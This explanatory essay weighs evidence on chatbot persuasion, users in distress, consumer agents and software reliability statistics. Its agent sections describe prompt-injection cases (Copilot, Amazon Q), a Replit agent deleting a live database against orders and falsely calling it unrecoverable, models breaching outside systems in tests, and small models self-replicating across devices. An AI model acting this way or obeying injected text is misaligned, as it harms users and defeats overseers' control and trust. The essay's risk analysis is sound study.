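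Chatbots can argue with one person at a time. In a trial of nearly 20,000 conversations about policy, leading models moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that nobody has found persuasion on this scale outside studies, although any campaign or intelligence agency could use the models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argues that the ability may be hard to turn into real influence.

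A field experiment from November 2026 helps to explain the difference. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy, without telling them, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
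- The last used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or about 21 points. Since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an open debate, Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

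This is the best available evidence that covert persuasion by an everyday chatbot is weak, at least on one policy. Still, a 1-point shift could decide a close vote if a chatbot with one slant nudged a whole electorate in the same direction. The trial didn't test that, because its chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so some of the shifts would cancel out across the group. On the other hand, changing someone's answer about one policy is easier than changing their vote.

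What a small shift becomes over several years depends on how much of it fades. Suppose the chatbot adds a shift w each week, and a fraction f of the accumulated shift survives to the next week. After n weeks the total is

w × (1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f)

If f is 0.5, the total reaches more than 99 percent of its maximum within eight weeks, so it will barely rise above 1 point. If f is 0.98, the total eventually levels off at about 6.7 points. If nothing fades, it passes 6 points after a year and keeps rising. All three cases give the same result at eight weeks. To tell them apart, researchers would need measurements at several times, including some after the persuasion had stopped.

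### Counting users in distress

Chatbots also raise worries about mental health. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of a crisis. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplied the share for psychosis or mania by the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed that month. The same calculation works for OpenAI's other categories of crisis.

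| What the conversations showed | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so adding up the last column would count some people twice. The numbers also include false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a test that finds every case but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000 will flag about ten healthy people for every sick one. The company calls its figures its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially.

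The larger difficulty is that these are counts of people in distress, and distress is common everywhere. Windows Central described the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for help with their mental health, but OpenAI's estimate covers anyone whose messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever they were asking about. A count of harm would need a comparison:

harm caused = users × (rate with the chatbot − rate the same people would have had without it)

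OpenAI published an estimate of the first rate, but nobody knows the second. If the second rate were 0.06 percent, ChatGPT would be adding 80,000 people to the weekly total, and if it were 0.08 percent, ChatGPT would be keeping 80,000 out of it. Most surveys can't detect a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point, so they couldn't show whether ChatGPT was hurting or helping these people.

The quality of the answers bears more directly on harm. OpenAI and the clinicians it consulted described how the model should respond, for example by not agreeing with delusions. In a test on more than 1,000 conversations about mental health, automated grading found that an earlier version of GPT-5 met the standard 27 percent of the time and an updated version 92 percent. OpenAI estimates that the update cut the rate of substandard answers in real conversations of this kind by 65 percent, but it gives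 neither the old rate nor the new one. The test's 8 percent failure rate can't be used as the new rate, because OpenAI chose the test conversations to provoke mistakes. Clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Some evidence comes from people who have come to harm. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusions, including dangerous ones. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre, where 61 percent of the patients whose psychosis seemed connected with a chatbot were having their first episode. Chatbots might be especially risky for people who are just becoming ill, or they might bring on illness in people who would have stayed well. First episodes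 might also be common among that centre's patients generally. Studies of people who are already ill can show how a chatbot makes a delusion worse, but not how often this happens among all users.

Even if the average effect is zero, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a reason to take the risk seriously. Within a few days, it made a widely used model more inclined to endorse users' doubts. If most of those 560,000 people had been using that model, they would have encountered the same flaw in the same week.

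### What short trials leave out

Defenders of the bounded-failure view can point out that studies mostly find small effects of feeds and chatbots on attitudes. Family, work, newspapers and other products also influence people, who can change their habits if a product makes them miserable. Because the harm is slow, these other influences and changes in habit have years to limit it, compared with seconds in a market crash.

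The usual reply is that trials lasting a few weeks can't detect slow harm. The persuasion figures show that this is correct about fading, and trials have two other limits.

Trials that randomly assign individuals compare people who live in the same society, so they measure a feed's direct effect on those individuals but miss any effect it has on everyone. Suppose a feed ranks angry headlines higher, and newspapers respond by writing more of them. People in the control group read those newspapers too, so both groups become angrier and the difference between them stays small.

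Trials are also too small to detect rare or very slight effects. Under a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. An effect of 0.36 requires about 120 people per group, while an effect of 0.034 requires nearly 14,000, although researchers can manage with fewer if they adjust for people's earlier answers. Severe outcomes require even larger groups. If 25 people in 100,000 enter hospital with a first psychosis each year (a round number for illustration), we would expect fewer than one such admission a year in a group of 3,160.

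However, anyone can defend a claim of slow harm, even a false one, by replying that the trial was too short. Such a claim becomes a serious hypothesis only when its supporters say what a longer or wider trial would find.

### A study that could tell them apart

Such a trial would randomise whole towns as well as the people in them. Researchers would choose, say, 200 towns in a country where a new kind of feed or chatbot has not yet been released. Nobody would get it in a third of the towns, half of the volunteers would get it in another third, and all of the volunteers would get it in the rest. After three years, the researchers would withdraw it from some users and follow them for another year. The two views predict different results for this trial.

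| Comparison | If effects are small and fade | If harm accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in the same town | A small gap that soon stops growing | A gap that widens each year |
| Non-users in towns with many users, and in towns with none | No gap | Less trust, more hostility or more violence where there are many users |
| Former users, a year after losing access | Little trace | Much of the change remains |

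The comparison between non-users matters most because only it can detect an effect on people who never used the product. The result could also be mixed, for example if effects last in each user but don't spread to anyone else.

For mental health, a company could run a simpler test by releasing each chatbot update first in randomly chosen regions and comparing hospital admissions with those in other regions. This would need regulators' consent, but nobody would have to read users' conversations. With 10 million users in each group and the rate above, each group would have about 2,500 first admissions for psychosis in a year. A difference of around 200 would stand out from chance, provided that there were enough regions and they were otherwise alike. That is 2 extra admissions per 100,000 users, or 16,000 a year among 800 million. The comparison would show whether one version was worse than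 another, but not whether having a chatbot is worse than having none. Testing that would require a group of people who don't use one, and such people are getting harder to find.

The town experiment would have practical problems too. People follow accounts in other towns, national newspapers reach everyone, and a company has little reason to hold back a product for years to find out whether it does damage. Researchers can get part of the answer from internet and Facebook outages. Müller and Schwarz, in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, found that the link between hostile Facebook posts and anti-refugee attacks in Germany was strongest where more people used Facebook, and that it weakened or disappeared during outages. But because outages are short, they reveal a feed's immediate effects and very little about its effects over ten years.

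A study of towns also could not test the last step of Kasirzadeh's account. It could measure how much a feed reduces trust, but not how much trust a country can lose before a shock causes it to collapse.

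## General-purpose models and agents in consumer products

A feed's ranking model can only put posts in order, however long it runs and however many people use it. Its only output is a score, so nobody can get it to explain how to make a poison. Many newer products run on general-purpose models, which can do far more than the product needs. A shop's chatbot may only have to answer questions about deliveries, but the model behind it can also write software, explain chemistry and imitate a letter from a bank.

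Like a narrow model, a general-purpose model can cause harm by doing its job badly, but it can also cause harm by doing well at a task its product wasn't built for. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, an early consumer product that could browse websites and use other software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*, the company treated the product as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, which activated extra safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Hardly any customers wanted such help, but any ability to provide it came with the general-purpose model.

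A model's extra abilities do no harm if the surrounding code blocks them. Kaestner and Vasilescu's mood-scoring program outputs only a score, so nothing its language model could generate about chemistry reaches anyone. An agent's code instead lets the model act, which makes the agent useful.

This also makes an agent's possible behaviour much harder to check. A spam filter has two options for each message, while an agent that picks one of 20 actions at each of ten steps has about 10 trillion possible sequences. Nearly all of them are harmless, but nobody can check them all to find the ones that aren't.

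### What Dots and Muse may do

In September 2026, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse, and OpenAI launched agents called Dots. A Dot keeps working between chats and has its own browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. It can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. At work, Dots can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

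Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, books, buys and negotiates for its user, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026). It draws up its own plan for a request and carries it out once the user authorises it.

Until December 2026, most individual subscribers needed a $100-a-month plan to use Dots. On 2 December, OpenAI made them available to subscribers on its $20 plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Forlini gives no number of users. Meta opened Muse first to iPhone and Android users in the United States, but wants to offer agents to the billions of people who use its services every day (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*).

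### Which limits an agent loosens

Six limits outside the model keep most failures of narrow systems small. Agents loosen nearly all of them, some much more than others.

| Limit | Spam filter | Dots and Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow outputs | Two folders | Messages, clicks and purchases across many websites |
| Limited authority | One inbox | Every account the user connects |
| Separation between users | An error in one inbox stays there | A separate computer for each user, but shared models |
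| Someone who can step in | The user checks the junk folder | Approvals and automatic checks, but work continues while the user is away |
| Reversible effects | Move the message back | A purchase can often go back to the shop, but a sent email can't be unsent |
| A written domain | Mail arriving at one service | Ongoing responsibilities of many kinds |

Separation between users is the safeguard that has survived best. Each Dot has its own computer, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), and Meta gives each Muse user a separate virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A corrupted file in one person's workspace should therefore not affect anyone else's. Separation does not protect against a flaw in the shared model, though OpenAI adds some variety by sending different tasks to different models.

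Limits on agents' authority have loosened within about a year. When ChatGPT agent reached a login page, it paused so that the user could take over the browser. OpenAI's help page also advised against vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." Dots can now sign in to websites with saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the sign-in, and the Dot then stays signed in until the session expires. If the user keeps passwords in 1Password, the model never receives the password and so can't leak it, but the agent can still do damage while it is signed in.

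According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), users can set rules for what a Dot may do on its own and must approve purchases made through ChatGPT's new Wallet feature.

The possible loss depends on the number of users as much as on the limits on each one. With 10 million accounts, the hypothetical payment agent described earlier could cost its customers $1.5 billion even with both limits in place, exceeding the property-damage threshold in California's SB 53. That would happen only if every customer had connected a means of payment and encountered the fault at about the same time. Banks would probably reverse many of the payments, and nobody would die.

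### Misuse by the user

An agent could cause great harm if a user misuses it, if an outsider steers it through text it reads, or if it pursues an ordinary task recklessly. Limits that help against one of these may be useless against another.

In misuse, the product does what its user asks, and the user wants to do harm. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. The harm was far short of a catastrophe, but the agent let one person do work that would once have taken a team.

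Spending caps and narrow permissions on the user's own accounts give little protection when the user carries out the harm, for example by following a chatbot's instructions for poisoning someone. The size of the harm then depends on what information the model can provide and what the user can do with it. The main protections are the model's refusals, filters on its output, and bans.

A safeguard that nearly always works can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each harmful request independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past it, a person who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the company bans people after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 1 percent per account. The protection then depends on how quickly the company notices the attempts and how easily a banned person can open another account.

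Several security experts worry more about misuse than about AI systems acting alone. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one says the more immediate danger is human attackers who use AI.

### Outsiders who steer the agent

A language model receives its user's request and the web page it is reading as one stream of text. It has learned to follow instructions but has no fully reliable way to tell which ones come from its user. An outsider can exploit this by hiding an instruction in a page, an email or a document, a technique called prompt injection. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says its protections for Dots reduce the risk from hidden instructions on web pages but do not remove it.

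In 2025 the security company Aim Security found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that many companies use. An outsider could have made the assistant leak internal data by sending an employee an email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

In July 2025 an attacker came closer to causing mass damage by slipping an instruction into an update of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, for the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Programmers had installed the affected add-on, which runs Amazon Q in a popular code editor, nearly a million times. Amazon said that a mistake in the attacker's code had stopped it from running and that no customer had lost anything, so the lack of damage was partly luck. Because the attack went through Amazon's own update, it was also a common-cause failure like the one that brought down CrowdStrike's customers.

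An attacker who doesn't control an update has to wait for agents to read the text. Suppose 1 percent of 10 million agents visit a page with a hidden instruction, and one in 1,000 of those follows it. The attacker then controls 100 agents, which may be enough to rob 100 people but is not a catastrophe. However, if each hijacked agent posts or emails the same instruction where other agents will read it, and this leads to more than one new hijacking, the number grows until something stops it, as in Nagaraj and Lee's model of spreading compromise.

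Limiting an agent's permissions helps because a hijacked agent can do only what they allow. A Dot with no connected bank account can't send the attacker money, whatever it reads.

### Agents that pursue a task recklessly

An agent can also do damage that nobody intends. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Its messages included the false claim that the data could not be restored. Lemkin restored it anyway, so the lasting damage was lost time and trust.

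The case shows that telling an agent not to do something doesn't reliably prevent it. Lemkin had told the agent not to make the change, but it still had the access needed to make it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the database that developers experiment on from the one that customers use. This separation limits the damage even if a later model also ignores its instructions.

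Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models from several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, entered the systems of outside organisations during security tests in 2026. Defenders of the bounded-failure view can reply that these incidents happened in tests, not in consumer products. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic was evaluating its models without the additional safeguards it puts on the public versions.

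This reply is correct, so the incidents don't count as failures of Dots or Muse. But it doesn't show that the product safeguards would have worked. The incidents are better evidence of what a model may do when safeguards are missing or broken, and so of how much depends on those safeguards.

### Small models on household devices

A company can switch off an agent that runs on its own computers, but not a copy that somebody else is running on a stranger's television. In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether small AI models could copy themselves from one cheap household device to another without human help. Anyone can download such models, and no company controls where they run.

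In one experiment described in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports two more experiments. In the first, 15 television boxes, each costing about $55, jointly ran a model with 26 billion parameters, though slowly. In the second, the researchers simulated a network of eight devices and told a model on one of them to spread to the rest. Of the downloadable models they tested, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials.

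With only five trials, a result like this would not be surprising if the true success rate were anywhere between about 28 and 99 percent.

Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Their success at one setup task rose over successive generations of copies, from 45 percent in the first to as much as 84 percent in later ones. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

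The researchers had made the tests easier than real life. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a ‘Digital Slime Mold’* that the break-in stage of one test was trivial, and that Anthropic described the result as an upper bound on real-world success. In another test, the researchers handled the security barriers themselves. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' software had started the AI programs, that the programs had orders to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and that it still did not support the headline.

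Kurtzer is right that the study did not demonstrate a small model spreading through people's homes, and Anthropic agrees that a full "rogue replicator" remains theoretical. It would need a model that can both complete the chain and run on cheap devices. As of October 2026, the models small enough for those devices could not complete the chain. GLM-5.2 could, but it has hundreds of billions of parameters, far too many for a television box. Experts had similarly objected to an earlier study that year, saying that copying a very large model across a company's network would be slow and conspicuous. That objection will be much weaker if small models become able to complete the chain.

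The number of devices infected by such a program would double every few days. If it doubled every three days, the program would spread from one device to a million in 60 days. That is much slower than a market crash, which can happen in seconds, and security companies could use the time to protect uninfected devices. But they would have nothing to roll back and no single machine to switch off.

A program that infected a million televisions would be a nuisance and a crime, but spreading alone would not cause a disaster. The televisions would become dangerous if the program, or someone who had gained control of it, used them to attack something that people's lives depend on.

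### Warnings from the UN panel

When the United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its abilities increase. He said the harm could come from the AI itself or from malicious users, and cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems (UN press release, 2026).

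The panel returned to the subject in September with a brief on agents, warning that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" because models are becoming more capable and harder to monitor. According to *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026), the panel also wrote that the probability of losing control of AI remains uncertain, but that the severity of such an event calls for far more attention and resources. It recommended reliable ways to shut a system down or cut off its tools, and using AI to monitor agents.

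Bengio's statement is close to the conclusion of the cannot-exclude argument, and it is significant because he speaks for a broad group of experts. But the lack of a guarantee is not an estimate of probability, and his statement is about future, more capable systems, so it does not show that a Dot or Muse could cause a catastrophe today.

### How much the safeguards add

Defenders also argue that agents are still unreliable at long tasks, so they should be unreliable at the long series of actions that a large harm would require. Defenders add that companies' products include safeguards that the bare models lack.

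If an agent succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes ten steps only 35 percent of the time. This is roughly why the small models in Anthropic's study could do the parts of the task but not the whole. A modest improvement in each step can remove most of the protection that this unreliability provides, since at 99 percent per step the agent completes all ten steps 90 percent of the time. An attacker can also run the agent again after a failure. And a reckless agent can do damage without a long chain of successes, as when Replit's agent deleted a database with a single command.

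The added safeguards are more substantial. OpenAI says a separate check runs before a Dot acts. Meta has a second agent, Sentinel, which helps ensure that Muse does nothing online without the user's approval, according to Schenck.

A checker adds less protection if it tends to miss the same things as the agent. Suppose 10 million agents each take ten actions a day and one action in 1,000 is harmful, for a total of 100,000 harmful actions a day. A checker that misses one in 100 harmful actions of every kind would let 1,000 through. If the checker runs on a similar model and tends to make the same mistakes, it might miss half of them and let 50,000 through. These figures are invented, but studies have found that language models share many errors. Plain code that refuses any payment above $50 avoids this problem because it applies the limit however reasonable the payment looks.

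### The further steps to a catastrophe

Even when an agent does something harmful and the checks miss it, much more has to go wrong before the harm becomes a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) sets out the steps. It is mostly about human extinction and other permanent disasters, but its first five steps also apply to catastrophes that people could recover from.

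| Step | Evidence from everyday agents |
|---|---|
| A dangerous process begins | Claude Code in criminal hands, the tampered update to Amazon Q, Replit's deleted database |
| It has serious effects in the real world | Stolen data from at least 17 organisations |
| The effects spread on a large scale | Amazon's update reached many users but did nothing, and models in Anthropic's study copied themselves only in a simulation |
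| People fail to stop it | Companies banned the criminal and fixed the flaws, and Lemkin restored the database |
| A catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation follows | None of these cases came near one |

For an existential catastrophe, people would also have to fail to preserve or rebuild what they need for a future. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations are widely dispersed and that some might adapt even after a severe disaster, so extinction needs a separate argument. They also list alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery as areas where failure could let a disaster happen. They think each step in the sequence requires separate evidence, and they give no probability for the whole.

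This is a useful correction to arguments that jump from a deleted database to the end of civilisation. Nobody has measured the chances involved, but if each of the four steps after the first had a one in ten chance of following from the one before, any one dangerous process would have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the steps may share causes. For example, a cyberattack that spreads through hospitals and power grids may also cut off the people who would have stopped it. If that raised the last two chances to one in two, the overall chance would be one in 400. With thousands of dangerous processes a year, either figure would be worrying.

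A long sequence gives defenders several places to interrupt it. Blocking one essential step closes that route, though Sienicki and Sienicki warn that others may remain open. With a reckless or hijacked agent, the second step is usually the easiest to block, because a company can withhold the permissions the agent would need to do serious damage, such as access to a power grid's controls. Misuse is harder to block at that step, since a person who has learned something dangerous from a chatbot can act on it without the agent. To close that route early, a company needs a model that either lacks the dangerous skill or reliably withholds it from people who mean to use it.

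## What testing and years of use can show

To stop misuse early, a company needs a safeguard that almost never fails. Its engineers can test the safeguard many times and count the failures. If millions of people already use the product, the engineers can also count the failures in its record of use. How much either count can show depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be.

### Three divided by n

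If each use of a product fails with probability p, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To put a ceiling on p with 95 percent confidence, engineers find the value at which such a clean record would be a 5 percent fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If a product is used n times without failing, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 clean uses, for example, that limit is one in 1,000. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. For 99 percent confidence it rises only to 4.6, so the test needs about one and a half times as many clean uses. Showing that failures are ten times rarer takes ten times as many. A single failure during the test raises the 3 to about 4.7 at 95 percent confidence.

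Here, 95 percent confidence means that a product with a failure rate of 3/n or worse would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. The chance that a product that passed has a failure rate below 3/n may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe about the product before the test.

The rule assumes that the product stays the same, the tests resemble real use, one result doesn't affect the next, and somebody notices every failure.

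### A billion hours

The best-known requirement for very rare failures is civil aviation's limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

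By the 3/n rule, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to confirm a rate of at most one failure per billion hours. That is about 340,000 years on one unit. A requirement too strict to confirm by testing is called ultra-high reliability.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives a similar figure for a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that exactly met this target would fail once in 10 billion hours on average, so ten copies running side by side would take an average of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to produce the first failure. But a single failure gives little information about the rate. To confirm the target with 95 percent confidence, the ten copies would have to run for about 342,000 years without any failure.

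Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the method work, because the common bugs turn up first. Butler and Finelli took a program whose chance of failing on each input had dropped from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

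Enough testing is practical in one case, when a system rarely has to act and engineers can test it much faster than it runs in service. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing, while a flight control program would need more than a million years. Language models can also answer test questions quickly and in parallel, but it is difficult to decide whether each answer was acceptable. If a grader overlooks half of all failures, the ceiling on the failure rate doubles to 6/n. If it overlooks every failure of one kind, the test gives no information about that kind.

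### How long will a clean record last?

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. They imagined an observer who starts out completely ignorant of a system's failure rate and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has a 50 percent chance of working for another 1,000, but only a 10 percent chance of working for another 9,000. An observer would have to watch a system work for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of working for another billion.

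An observer who starts with some knowledge of the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from what they believed before the test. In another of their examples, a system must have even odds of lasting a million hours, and engineers can test it for only a thousand. To conclude after the test that the system meets the requirement, the observer must practically believe that it does before the test starts.

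A company might base its confidence in a new system on its past products. If all n systems built with a development method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is 1 in 12. The formula also assumes that the next system is similar to the others, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They also examined proofs, backup versions and combinations of evidence, and concluded that nobody had a way to confirm ultra-high reliability in systems that rely on complex software.

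Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They held that its basic message was still valid and noted that some requirements had become harder to meet. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a failure probability of one in 10 million each time it was called on. A newer proposed reactor needed one in a billion.

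Littlewood and Strigini also corrected some of their supporters, who had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody could confirm reliability. They had set no such limit, and thought it absurd to apply the same one to every system. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the judgments of which results were correct could be trusted. The cannot-exclude argument is sometimes stated as if it applied to all software, but in Littlewood and Strigini's version, whether reliability can be confirmed depends on the particular system, the claim and the evidence.

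### Many units, one world

Makers of consumer products can gather operating hours faster than aircraft makers because they have more units in use. A million units running around the clock accumulate 3 billion hours in 3,000 hours, or about four months. If none of them fails in that time, the maker can claim a failure rate below one in a billion per hour for a single unit. Testing just one unit for long enough to support the same claim would take 340,000 years.

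Operating a large fleet can confirm very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the American telephone network, whose switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year. Then, on 15 January 1990, a software fault that the switches shared disrupted long-distance calls across the country.

The earlier record did not reveal this risk because it measured how often single units fail, not how often they all fail together. The 3/n rule applies to independent trials, and when an event strikes all units at once, a million units count as one trial. The four months that put a single unit's failure rate below one in a billion per hour are only a third of a year of evidence about the fleet as a whole, so they put the rate of fleet-wide failures below about nine a year.

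People have only one world in which to watch for a catastrophe that would affect a whole society. Ten years without one put the yearly rate below about 3/10. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take 3 million years without a catastrophe. The true rate may be far lower than 3/10, and most people have good reasons to think so, apart from the ten-year record.

Defenders of the bounded-failure view might pool the records of many products, which lowers the ceiling on the risk from a typical product but not on the risk from all of them together. If 1,000 different ML products have each run for ten years without causing a catastrophe, that makes 10,000 product-years, and the ceiling for each product falls to 3 in 10,000 per year. But the public is exposed to all 1,000, and 1,000 times 3 in 10,000 is 0.3 again. The pooled figure also applies only to products like the ones in the pool,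 so twenty years of experience with spam filters is very weak evidence about agents that can spend money.

Smaller fleet-wide failures are more common, so researchers could record their sizes and use the pattern to estimate how likely larger ones are, as insurers do with floods. This would give a lower estimate than 0.3, but it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the largest failure anyone has seen, which may not be true when failures are correlated.

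### Robotaxis and the 275 million miles

Self-driving cars are the everyday ML product whose safety is best documented, because crashes are visible and companies report them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how much driving would show that such cars are at least as safe as human drivers. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If cars drive n miles without a death, we can be 95 percent confident that their death rate is below about 3/n, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without one. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

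That is the easiest case, because real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough for them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the safety of their cars by test driving alone before selling them. Companies could collect more miles by putting more cars on the road, but the public would bear the risk while the evidence came in. RAND warned in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that accurate measurement might have to wait until very many of the cars were on the road.

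When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by itself. Its successor, Waymo, had reached 270 million by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. In an analysis from September 2026 that covers five metropolitan areas, Waymo reports the following differences from human drivers over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers |
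|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% |
| Any injury | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. By Waymo's count, its cars had 47 fewer serious crashes up to March 2026 than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 50. That is a reduction of 94 percent. Allowing for luck, the true reduction is at least 84 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided that the comparison with human drivers is fair.

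It is harder to judge whether the comparison with human drivers is fair. The figures cover ordinary roads, not motorways, in the areas where Waymo operates. Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer reviewed, but that analysts see limits in the data because the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on those roads, but not that they would do so in snow, on country lanes or in a city where they have never driven.

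The record is much weaker for deaths, which Waymo's summary combines with serious injuries. At the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, there would be about three deaths in 270 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes over that distance, the evidence would fall just short of showing with 95 percent confidence that they were safer than the average driver. With one death, the upper limit on their death rate would rise to about 1.8 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate, and the miles would be too few to show whether the cars were safer or more dangerous than people.

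The crash figures also leave out most of what went wrong in San Francisco in December 2025, because a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance hasn't crashed. A count of miles can't rule out a faulty update that makes thousands of cars misjudge the same kind of junction on the same day. Years of service are the relevant measure for that risk. Waymo launched its first commercial taxi service in December 2018 (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*). Eight years without a fleet-wide crash would put the rate below about 0.4 a year, and even that limit is optimistic, because the fleet was tiny in the early years.

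### Adding what engineers already believe

The 3/n rule uses only the test results, but engineers usually know more. For example, they may have thoroughly checked a car's simple backup system. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with the test results. It starts from a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it as results come in.

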